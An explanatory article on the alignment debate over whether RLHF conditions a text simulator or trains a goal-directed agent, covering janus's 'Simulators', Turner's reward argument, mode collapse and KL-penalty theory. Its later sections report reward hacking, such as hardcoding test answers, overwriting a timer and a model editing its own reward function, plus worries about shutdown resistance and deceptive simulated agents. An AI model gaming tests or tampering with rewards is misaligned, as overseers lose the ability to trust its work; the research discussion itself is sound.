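# Does RLHF shape a simulator or train a goal-directed agent? The debate among alignment researchers

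## How language models are trained, and the claim that they are simulators (September 2022)

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Developers first train the network to predict text, most of it written by people, and then adjust it so that its output suits users. The best-known way to adjust it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

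Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about what RLHF does to the network. A model that has only learned to predict text can continue a physics paper or a villain's monologue, and it is hard to identify a goal that it pursues. Some researchers think that the model still works this way after RLHF, which selects one of the many characters it can imitate. Others think that RLHF builds a goal-directed agent, a system that chooses actions for their expected effect on outcomes it prefers. The disagreement matters for safety because the classic worries, that AI systems will gather power or resist shutdown, are about agents. Much of the argument has taken place on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites, and much of its vocabulary comes from "Simulators", an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus posted in September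 2022.

### Prediction, fine-tuning and human feedback

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model takes the start of a passage and outputs probabilities for the next token. An optimization procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log p over an enormous collection of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model with only this training is called a base model. To generate text with one, a program draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

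Base models make poor assistants. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline under a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had received further training, including RLHF, answered the same prompt with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

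The usual first step after pretraining is supervised fine-tuning. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only on chosen examples of questions with good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts.

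RLHF proper starts with ratings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to turn a prompt x and a response y into a single score r(x, y). For each pair of ranked responses, training lowered

−log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The difference between two scores thus stands for the log-odds that a contractor would prefer one response to the other. It is a noisy target: the contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

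Last comes the update to the language model, which reinforcement learning calls the policy, a rule that gives a probability to each possible output. The model wrote responses to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm shifted the model's parameters to raise

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)).

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, and π₀(y|x) is the probability it assigned before RLHF began. The second term, the KL penalty, reduces the reward as the model moves away from its starting point, and β controls the size of the reduction. Ouyang and colleagues measured the distance from the fine-tuned model; other accounts measure it from the base model. The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and a language model trained too hard to raise its reward score ends up exploiting the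 reward model's mistakes. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

A single RLHF update differs less from a pretraining update than the name suggests. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) derives the gradient, the direction in which training moves the parameters, and finds that it is the same as in ordinary prediction training except that each generated response is weighted by its reward. An RLHF step is therefore a little like pretraining on the model's own writing, with better answers counting for more. But pretraining uses text that people wrote beforehand, while in RLHF the model writes the text and its score depends on what it wrote. The consequences of a response are still limited in the setup that Lambert describes, because each episode is one prompt and one response, and the response does not affect the next prompt.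 RLHF is also now only one part of the training that follows pretraining, since developers add reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems.

### The rule and the things it generates

janus wrote "Simulators" while working at Conjecture, an alignment company, and drew on long experience of writing with the base model GPT-3. ChatGPT did not yet exist. Alignment theory at the time had a stock of categories for advanced AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had popularized: agents that pursue a goal, oracles that answer questions truthfully, genies that carry out commands, and tools. janus argued that GPT-3 fitted none of them. It would write for a character with one aim and then, given a different prompt, for a character with the opposite aim. It did not try to answer questions correctly either, because its training had rewarded realistic text, and realistic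 people are often wrong.

janus proposed the category of simulator for a model that is trained to predict and can generate many different characters and processes. Anything it generates is a simulacrum (plural simulacra). janus explained the difference by analogy with physics. The laws of physics govern everything a student does in an exam, but when the student fails, nobody concludes that the laws of physics haven't learned the material. Knowledge and aims belong to the student, who is a particular arrangement of matter evolving under those laws. Similarly, the network is a rule for getting from one state of a text to the next, and beliefs or goals belong to whatever the text currently depicts. Several simulacra can share a scene, and the rule still applies after one of them dies or the chapter ends. On this account, the question "Is GPT an agent?" is badly formed until one specifies whether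 it is about the simulator or a simulacrum.

From this, janus derived the *prediction orthogonality thesis*, which holds that a system whose only objective is prediction can portray agents with any goals, and with any level of skill in pursuing them up to the limit of its own capability. Even a very capable predictor can therefore portray an incompetent agent. The thesis adapts an older one, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, by adding the premise that agents can be predicted. It also assumes, as janus acknowledged, that training has actually produced a network whose objective is prediction.

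janus argued against viewing the simulator as an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. Such an agent, janus expected, would steer towards dull, repetitive text whenever it could, because that makes later tokens easier to predict, and would resist being switched off. Pretraining gives no incentive for either behavior. The model predicts text in documents that already exist, and its predictions never become part of them. Nobody samples its output during pretraining and scores what follows, so a prediction can't earn a better score by making later text more predictable.

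janus offered a contrasting case in generative adversarial networks, where one network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. A network of this type trained on anime pictures tended to draw characters in poses that hid their hands. Hands are hard to draw, and training judged the images it chose to produce, so avoiding hands paid off. The aim of matching the real pictures is close to a predictor's aim, but the incentives differ because the training scores samples. RLHF scores samples too, which is a reason to doubt that the argument about pretraining carries over to it unchanged.

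*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a later LessWrong post, uses the term consequence-blindness for the lack of an incentive to steer later text, and distinguishes it from short-sightedness. A base model may well compute things about the future, since working out the likely replies in a chess game helps it predict the next move. Training also shapes early computation to serve later predictions. For example, a model that reads "The Eiffel Tower" begins to retrieve the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". The model does not choose a token for its effect on later text in either case. The post concedes that training data is no longer independent of language models' behaviour once it contains text they wrote. It also concedes that a training objective without an incentive to steer does not guarantee a network without the disposition to do so. Consequence-blindness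 does not make the output harmless either, since a faithful prediction of what a power-seeking character would do is itself a power-seeking action.

### What "Simulators" left open about RLHF

"Simulators" does not argue that a chatbot is still a simulator and that RLHF merely fixes which character it plays, though summaries often credit it with showing this. Its definition of a simulator covers models trained with a predictive objective on existing data, and it discusses reinforcement learning mainly as a contrast, the method that "produces agents by default". It briefly mentions InstructGPT, along with the programming model Codex, as an example of genie-like behaviour. There, janus remarked that following instructions is only one exploitable part of the patterns in human language. The remark is consistent with the idea that RLHF selects a single character, but janus did not develop it.

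In a list of topics for future posts, janus asked how the behaviour of pretrained simulators should be expected to diverge from the simulation objective once developers modify them with RLHF or similar methods. The question assumes some divergence but doesn't specify what kind. In the discussion under the essays, janus called the matter a very high priority and leaned against the view, which later became common, that RLHF selects a character. janus thought some form of RLHF might preserve the simulator, but that the form OpenAI and Anthropic were using did not, and that the models' outputs had often become almost deterministic. (janus soon wrote about this narrowing as "mode collapse".) The view that RLHF selects a character is a later extension of the framework, and its most developed form, the persona selection model, needs its own evidence.

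### Predicting without simulating an author

The essay met objections even as a description of base models, including critical reviews by Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Habryka held that the core thesis was wrong. His best example is a web page that prints a hash, a scrambled code that is easy to compute from a piece of text and practically impossible to reverse, followed by the original text. The person who made the page had the text first and computed the hash from it. A model reading the page sees the hash first and would have to reverse it to predict the text, so imitating that person's thinking doesn't help. Habryka thought that much of what language models do is straightforward problem-solving of this sort. He also noted that even an actor playing a part does a good deal of thinking that the character does not do.

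Yudkowsky (2023), an early theorist of AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it. If a line gives the product of two primes and then the primes themselves, its writer only had to multiply them, but a model predicting the line has to factor the product. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting what an experiment found, which perhaps no human could have done. Human errors are also harder to predict than to make, and someone who can predict a person's mistakes exactly and act them out need not be prone to them. Yudkowsky concluded that prediction can require more than human ability, and that it would be surprising if networks trained on it ended up thinking as humans do.

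Yudkowsky's argument refutes the claim that a model trained on human text can never exceed the humans who wrote it. It is weaker as an objection to janus, because "Simulators" also holds that a perfect predictor would be more formidable than anyone it predicts, and because, as one commenter complained, Yudkowsky's title makes a claim about what the trained networks are while his examples concern only the task they train on.

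Defenders of the essay replied that Habryka had looked for the simulation in the wrong place. Zack M. Davis agreed that language models are predictors and probably do not work by stepping a simulation forward in time, and he conceded that janus might have picked a better word. Another commenter said the essay meant that the sampling of text is the simulation, with the text so far as its state and the network supplying the rule for the next state, regardless of how the network computes each step. Habryka countered that almost any system that runs in steps would then count as a simulator, including AlphaZero, the game-playing program that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. The reply was that a base model takes on whatever its prompt implies, whereas AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen, would play the moves it rates highest rather than continue in Carlsen's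 style.

That reply seems right about what janus meant, though some of the theory's admirers had encouraged the confusion. LessWrong's summary page described the learned rule as "the mechanics underlying our world", and a commenter who defended the essay agreed that this went too far. The reply also narrows the claim. If "simulator" describes how text unfolds under sampling, we can infer little from it about what the network has learned internally, and so little about how further training will change the network. To predict what a base model will write, one defender suggested working out what real process most likely produced the text so far, then asking what that process would write next. He thought this was a good first approximation, but said that it does not work for models after RLHF.

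### Three questions that the debate merges

Whether a model is still a predictor after RLHF depends on what "predictor" means. The network still takes in text and outputs probabilities for the next token. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on Scott Alexander's blog, argues that the label fits only at some levels of description, and that at those levels humans are also predictors, of their next sensation. In janus's stricter sense, a predictor's probabilities estimate how some body of text would continue. RLHF pushes the probabilities towards a different target, and whether they still estimate this is a substantive question.

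Whether the model pursues goals is a separate question from whether it is still predicting text. A pure predictor can produce competent planning by portraying a planner, so goal-directed behaviour does not prove that prediction has stopped. Poor prediction does not prove that a model is an agent either, since a model that answered every request with the same stock refusal would predict human text very badly without being much of an agent.

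A separate question is whether a model with goals has reward itself as its goal. Rewarding a chatbot for finishing users' programs might train it to pursue finished programs or to pursue high scores. The two look alike as long as finishing programs is the only way to score well. Once the model finds that it can alter the test, only the pursuit of high scores would give it a reason to do so. A model that pursued finished programs would still have a goal, but that goal would not be reward.

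## Turner's argument about reward and janus's reports of mode collapse (2022)

In July 2022, a few weeks before "Simulators" appeared, Alex Turner published *Reward is not the optimization target* on LessWrong. He argued against the common assumption that a capable system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. Turner had robots and game-playing agents in mind more than chatbots, and said he had not yet analyzed training that starts from a pretrained language model. His argument still bears on RLHF because it is about the kind of update that RLHF uses.

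### One step of reinforcement learning

In a policy-gradient method, the policy samples an action, receives a reward, and changes its parameters by

learning rate × reward × gradient of log π(action).

The gradient here is the direction that most quickly makes the sampled action more likely. Take a policy with two actions, A and B, and one adjustable score for each, both starting at zero. The policy exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total to get probabilities, so each action starts at 50%. Suppose the policy samples A, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. The gradient is +0.5 for A's score and −0.5 for B's, so the scores move to 0.25 and −0.25, and the probability of A rises to about 62%. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 73%, a reward of 0 would have left it at 50%, and a reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 38%.

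Reward only scales the step, reversing it when negative. The calculation doesn't give the policy a representation of reward or a preference for it. In a large network, the step strengthens whatever internal computation made A likely, which may have had nothing to do with reward.

Turner defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button each time it puts trash in a can. On Turner's account, the robot's computations at those moments mostly concern trash and cans, so pressing the button strengthens those computations. The robot may later learn what the button does, but training has never strengthened plans for getting it pressed. If the robot cares about putting trash away, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train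 it to press buttons instead.

Turner responded to the objection that training selects for policies that get high reward, and so should produce policies that pursue it. He compared training to evolution, which selected for inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success at passing on one's genes) but produced people who mostly care about other things. He added that selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies reward. For example, if the goal in every training level is the only red object, the agent may learn to seek red objects.

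The analogy to evolution shows that selecting for something does not guarantee a system that pursues it, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what language models will do. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for selection to strengthen, whereas a language model has been trained on text about reward functions before reinforcement learning begins. The brain's reward system is a closer parallel, but the evidence from it is mixed. Turner conceded that some people value reward for its own sake, and expected intelligent agents trained by reinforcement learning to value it weakly.

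### Objections to Turner's argument

Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, agreed that trained policies probably don't purely optimize anything, but thought Turner had missed a pressure towards reward-seeking. If a system understands its situation well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will score higher than trying to do the task, and gradient descent should favour that policy over time. The two policies score equally only if the reward matches task completion perfectly, which Christiano called an extremely strong condition. Human ratings don't meet it, since raters sometimes prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a correct one. A defender of Turner replied that the order of events matters, because an agent might come to care about the task while reward and task completion still coincide. By the time it could tell them apart, it might be capable enough to protect that goal.

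Another objection concerned model-based systems, which plan by predicting the result of each course of action and picking the best. One critic offered AlphaZero, which searches ahead through possible moves in this way, as an exception to Turner's thesis. Turner answered that it might be pursuing something that had accompanied reward in training, such as winning or capturing pieces. The critic replied that such programs do optimize reward, because they give up pieces or territory to make a narrow win safer, and their reward depends on winning, not on the margin. This is evidence against capturing pieces as the goal, but winning and reward coincide in Go, so the program's play cannot show which of the two it pursues. In September 2023 Turner added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, as in the example with A and B.

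The same critic thought the thesis failed even with this limit, because model-free training can itself produce a policy that tracks reward. For example, a task might have two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and the levers might sometimes swap. A simple network with no memory that has learned to pull the left lever keeps pulling it after a swap, until more training slowly reverses the habit. A network that receives its past rewards as input can learn to switch after a few failures, without further changes to its parameters. The update rule is the same for both networks. A language model also has a memory, in the text so far, but in the RLHF setup that Lambert describes, its score never appears in that text, so the model would have to infer what scores well.

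Some readers thought few researchers made the mistake Turner was criticizing. A coauthor of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how a trained system's goal can differ from its training objective, wrote that the paper already contained the basic point. Turner answered that people accept the point when someone states it but then reason as if it were false. He later described a talk in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, claimed that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. Turner objected and Bengio disagreed, though Turner thought Bengio later seemed to back away from the claim.

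Even after the objections, Turner's argument leaves the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a system wants reward, because being trained with reward does not by itself show this. Whether some systems come to want reward anyway is an empirical question.

### Turner's reassessment in 2025

By 2025 language models were often cheating on programming tasks, and people asked Turner whether this refuted his argument. In December he replied with *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He wrote that the term "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the numerical reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to score well, such as hardcoding the answers to a test. Turner held that nearly everything people had observed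 was specification gaming, which his 2022 essay had not ruled out.

The boundary can be hard to place. One reader brought up a model that, told to minimize a function's running time, overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another reader classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would make this specification gaming. A third doubted that the distinction matters much, since a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. (The terminology has not settled: *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post from March 2026, divides the term along different lines.)

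Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that reward-seeking was unlikely because it would have to take hold early in training, before an agent knows what reward is. Language models already know what reward is when reinforcement learning begins, because they have read about it. They can therefore think about reward from the first step, and by Turner's own account of how reinforcement learning updates a model, reward can strengthen those thoughts. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that standard training will not produce it spontaneously.

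Turner cited the low rate of reward tampering in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) as evidence. Researchers trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that it could game, then gave it the chance to edit its own reward function. It did so in well under 1% of trials. The paper, however, emphasized that tampering occurred at all, since the training tasks had not included it. Rare tampering is also weak evidence about the other kind of reward optimization, in which a system leaves the signal alone but chooses actions because they score well. Turner acknowledged that researchers had no reliable test for that motive.

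He made two predictions and specified what would falsify each. The first would fail if a published result showed that a system trained with ordinary reinforcement learning chose reward without the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the reward signal itself. The second would fail only if researchers could also rule out that the model was acting out stereotypes about AI from its pretraining text.

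A test published in July 2026 comes close to the first. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on invented documents. In one copy's documents, graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If a model follows the grader, the two copies should write different code. The difference grew as reinforcement learning went on, but it stayed small when the documents contrasted two authorities other than the grader. In a separate example, a late checkpoint answered 4 when asked for a random odd number, next to a stray block of data suggesting that a grader rewarded even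 ones.

That answer fits Turner's 2022 definition, which requires only that a system reliably prefer reward without the task. It does not meet his stricter 2025 criteria, because the model did not try to alter the signal. Under those criteria, a model could come to pay very close attention to its graders without ever falsifying his prediction. Højmark and colleagues also did not try to distinguish models that value a grader's approval in itself from models that seek it for some further purpose.

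### janus's observations of text-davinci-002

Turner's essay was about what reinforcement learning need not produce. In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (November 2022), janus described an apparent effect of this kind of training. The post compared davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, an OpenAI instruction-following model that janus, like many others, believed to be a product of RLHF.

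When janus asked whether bugs are real, davinci's replies varied widely. text-davinci-002 replied almost identically each time that there was no one answer, often giving the next token a probability above 99%. Similar narrowing appeared in stories about a lawyer hired by Google's chatbot LaMDA, where the narrator kept leaving just as the plot began. OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on anything similar, which counts against janus's initial suspicion that it had memorized a response to controversial questions.

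janus ran a cleaner test by asking the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. The davinci model spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while text-davinci-002 put far more on 97 than on any other number. A different prompt could make 33 or 42 the most likely answer instead, and when the prompt described a fair die, the model gave the highest number the most probability. It is hard to explain these patterns as something that human raters wanted.

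janus also edited the model's answers partway through and let it continue. In one test janus inserted a sentence about people who "naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The model accommodated the change, then returned to its usual conclusion that individuals must decide for themselves whether bugs are real, word for word. janus called such endpoints attractors and found no counterpart in the base model.

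Raising the temperature did not help either. Temperature divides the log-probabilities before sampling, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text stayed close to the template but soon degenerated into word salad. Flattening the distribution enough to weaken the favourite also makes nonsense likely, so training had done more than lower the temperature. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a similar failure in newer models. When asked to choose evenly among options, they gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts the favourite led its rival by over 14 units of log-probability, making it more than a million times as likely. At a temperature of 2, it would still be about 1,100 times as likely.

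janus wrote that this behaviour resembled "a coherent goal-directed agent more than a simulator". A base model treats a prompt as a partial description of many possible worlds, and each sample follows a different one. text-davinci-002 gave almost no probability to most continuations that fitted the prompt, and it found its way back to a particular outcome after a disturbance, much as an agent does when something blocks its path. janus added that the significance of the resemblance was still unclear.

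The resemblance is weak evidence of a goal, since a marble released anywhere in a bowl also ends up at the bottom. A goal-directed model would have to choose its words because of what they lead to, and a strong habit could bring a model back to the same sentence without any such choice.

janus reported a more suggestive anecdote from Christiano. While Christiano was at OpenAI, the team accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories all came to end in wedding parties. The transitions usually made sense, but at least once the model ended its story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. janus thought this might be an early form of seeking options, because a section break lets the writer ignore everything that came before. It could also be a habit, since training would strengthen section breaks whenever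 a wedding and a high score happened to follow them. janus predicted that the model would use section breaks this way more often when the prompt offered no quick way to reach a wedding, but as far as Christiano knew, OpenAI did not investigate.

### The correction, and imitation of successes

Later that month janus learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and announced this in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. The behaviour that looked like an agent's had come from training a model to predict chosen text. However, OpenAI's Jan Leike said the highly rated outputs came mostly from previously trained models and rarely from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, fine-tuning might have copied their behaviour, and nobody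 outside OpenAI could check whether it had.

The correction also exposed how little separates the two methods at the level of a single update. Their gradients, which *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) sets side by side, differ only in whose responses they use and in the weighting by reward. Now let the reward be 1 for a response that passes some test and 0 for one that fails. Failures contribute nothing, and successes all have the same weight, so

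average of r × gradient over all responses = p × average gradient over successful responses,

where p is the model's success rate. The right-hand side is fine-tuning on the successes, scaled by p. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same relation for a more general way of sampling. In the earlier example, the step that took action A from 50% to 62% is also the step that fine-tuning on A would take.

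The match is exact only while the samples come from the model in training. After the first update, fine-tuning keeps imitating the original successes, whereas reinforcement learning draws new ones from the changed model. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, shows how much this can matter. Suppose one action succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and a policy chooses between them evenly. Perfectly imitating its successes yields a policy that picks the better action 50.5% of the time, which closes only 1% of the gap to always picking it. This imitation is conditioning in the strict sense, since the new policy has the old one's probabilities given that it succeeded. But if each new policy's successes are imitated in turn, the small shifts compound. After 100 rounds the better action has a probability of about 88%, and with more rounds this approaches 100%. Repeated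 often enough, imitating a policy's own successes leads to the same result as maximizing reward.

In practice, reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning on successes by more than repetition. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a small base model on counting problems with both methods, using the same prompts and automatic checker. Reinforcement learning reached 77.8% on new problems, while fine-tuning on one batch of successes reached 66.9%, no better than the untrained model. Repeating the fine-tuning for three rounds, with fresh samples each time, closed about 30% of the gap. The reinforcement learning algorithm also scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, so it makes failed responses less likely, which imitating successes does not directly do. Even so, when each model had 64 attempts at a problem, the base model solved as many problems as the models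 trained with reinforcement learning. On this one family of tasks, reinforcement learning made the model much more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

### Later tests of mode collapse

In March 2023, researchers at Conjecture tested the next OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, which had in fact been trained with RLHF. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* compares the entropy of the models' probabilities, a measure of how widely they are spread. Text-davinci-003 did not show the preference for 97, and across four prompts the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy. The LaMDA story was also poor evidence, because davinci's narrator tended to leave too, at least at a low temperature.

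Readers objected that the entropy of single tokens may miss the kind of sameness that users notice, since a model can have many options for each word and still end every story at a wedding. One reader found text-davinci-003 far harder to steer away from cheerful rhyming verse than its predecessor, and suggested comparing the meanings of whole samples.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, tracked how diversity changed at each stage of post-training for Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published the training data and intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity, training on preferences between pairs of answers removed another 4%, and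 reinforcement learning restored 4%. In the version that answers directly, the same three stages removed 38%, 23% and 5%. When the developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, the model kept 93% of its diversity.

These figures do not rule out RLHF as a cause of lost diversity, because the reinforcement learning stage used automatically checkable rewards and the preference stage is closer to human feedback. The models that kept 93% had also improved less, solving 50–61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while the reasoning version solved 93%. Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. On one programming benchmark, narrowing among correct solutions accounted for less than a tenth of the drop.

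Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep loss in the reasoning version to its fine-tuning examples, which came from only two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports that explanation, finding that fine-tuning can raise or lower a model's diversity towards that of its training data. But both of those models had been trained with reinforcement learning. As with text-davinci-002, the reasoning version may have picked up its narrowness from the models it imitated.

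## Whether light RLHF is safer than strong reinforcement learning (2022 to 2024)

If repeatedly imitating successes can lead to the same policy as maximizing reward, we learn little about a training method's safety from its name. How far the training moves the model may matter more, and in RLHF the KL penalty limits that distance. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the penalty also changes which policy is optimal.

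### How a KL penalty turns reward into evidence

Without a penalty, the policy with the highest average reward gives all its probability to the best-scoring response, or shares it among responses that tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. A better reward model would not prevent it, because even a reward that matched human preferences perfectly would favour always giving the top-scoring answer. The post *Compendium of problems with RLHF* treats OpenAI's wedding-party model as a sign that reinforcement learning makes models more goal-directed. But collapse onto weddings is mathematically expected when training pushes any policy hard towards positive sentiment, whether or not the model has a goal.

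With the penalty, training maximizes the average, over the model's own responses, of

r(x) − β log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

where x is a whole response and the prompt is left out for brevity. Moving the reward inside the logarithm gives

−β log( π(x) / (π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β)) ).

The quantities π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) do not generally add up to 1. Dividing each by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities:

π*(x) = π₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z.

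The objective now equals β log Z minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. That divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies match. Since Z does not depend on π, the best policy is π*.

The formula has the shape of Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the weight of the evidence and rescales the results. Here π₀ is the prior and exp(r(x)/β) is the evidence. Suppose a base model can give three responses:

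| Response | Base probability | Reward | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.25 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.002 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 2 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 1 |

At β = 1, a policy that always answered C would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of log 10 (about 2.3), for a total of −0.3. The unchanged base model would score 0.5, and the best policy would score 0.77.

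The β = 1 column can be reproduced without training by sampling from the base model and keeping every C, each B with a probability of 37%, and each A with a probability of 14%. The remaining responses follow the base model's distribution given that they passed a random test, which is conditioning in the strict sense. The same procedure works for β = 0.25, but keeps only about 2% of the Bs and 0.03% of the As. Light and strong training therefore lie on one scale, and the formula contains no point at which conditioning stops. The base model loses its influence only when the penalty disappears entirely, because nothing then determines how the policy should choose among equally good responses.

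Korbak and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. They noted that maximizing reward degrades text unless a KL penalty keeps the model close to the original. They also noted that a method other than reinforcement learning, which pulls the model towards a target distribution, performs about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty. This is a good reason to think of RLHF's target as a conditioned model.

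Training may not reach the target, because a run may stop well short of the optimum or the network may be unable to represent it. Korbak and colleagues called their account preliminary and said it did not yet explain how reward grows with distance from the starting model in actual RLHF runs. The result also concerns only the probabilities of outputs, so a network could match π* exactly through an internal process that looks nothing like prediction. In the InstructGPT recipe, π₀ is the model after supervised fine-tuning, so even perfect training would condition that model rather than the base model.

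The formula also does not make the selected text safe. If C is a flattering falsehood that raters like, a smaller β makes it more likely.

### The RLHF conditioning hypothesis

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked how much useful work people could safely get from a model that only predicts. They listed many things a pretrained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics and a deceptive agent seeking power, and then explored the possibility that it is a predictive model of the world. Such a model is like one that predicts what a camera will show, but its camera is the process by which developers collect text from the internet. To predict the text, it has to model the world that produced it.

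A prompt conditions this model on the existence of some text, and the model infers what else is probably true. It can infer earlier events from later ones. For example, if someone will find buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was probably there yesterday. Hubinger and colleagues also count fine-tuning as conditioning when it yields the pretrained model's distribution given some evidence, and they list reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as one way to do this. The RLHF conditioning hypothesis is the idea that ordinary RLHF works this way.

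The hypothesis matters because their safety arguments are about predictors. They argue that prediction is a simple objective, so training is more likely to produce a model that really has it than one that really has a more complicated objective. They also assume that the predictor is consequence-blind. If RLHF only conditions the predictor on evidence, these arguments still apply, and developers can concentrate on what that evidence implies. The arguments may no longer apply to the model people use if RLHF does something else.

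Even if the hypothesis is true, a high rating shows only that a rater approved of the answer, which may still be wrong. A predictor can be conditioned on what its data could record, and that includes the approval but not whether the answer is correct. The model's output then depends on what sort of author it infers would win that approval, which could be a careful expert or a skilled flatterer. Hubinger and colleagues worried most about predictors that portray other AI systems, some of them malign, without the users knowing. Strong selection could make this worse, since an answer far better than people normally write is some evidence that a person did not write it.

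Hubinger and colleagues did not treat the hypothesis as established. They thought the predictive framework could accommodate RLHF but were unsure it was the best one. There are also practical reasons for caution about the KL penalty. Developers choose β to make the model useful, and that value may not keep it predictive. They measure the penalty only on responses to training prompts. A large change in behavior can produce only a modest penalty. Suppose the base model gives a certain kind of response once in a million times. Training it to always respond that way can add as little as log(1,000,000), or about 14 units, to the KL divergence. Over a response of 500 tokens, that is less than 0.03 units per token.

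### Conditioning on ratings directly

If RLHF is safe because it conditions the model, developers could try conditioning the model without RLHF. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, argued for this in December 2022. His proposal borrowed from decision transformers, networks that learn to predict actions given the score those actions went on to earn. People rate a collection of texts, developers put each rating at the front of its text, and the model trains on next-token prediction as usual. To get a good answer, a user prompts the model with a high rating followed by the question.

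Steiner thought that the rating-conditioned model and an RLHF model would be trying to do different things even if their answers looked alike. RLHF trains something like an agent in a world of text, which acts by producing words and steers towards the passages it prefers. The rating-conditioned model still learns how texts with each rating are distributed, so it should keep the variety that RLHF tends to remove. This helps a user who wants several continuations to choose from. The user can also ask for a score that is good but still common among human writers, and the resulting answers should exploit the raters' weaknesses less than the highest-scoring answers would.

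Steiner thought conditioning tends to perform worse, because learning the whole distribution is harder than learning to produce good answers. Asking for extreme scores also brings the exploitation back, because the problem is in the texts that earn those scores, whichever method finds them. He was unsure how useful conditioning would be for systems that act in the world as well as write.

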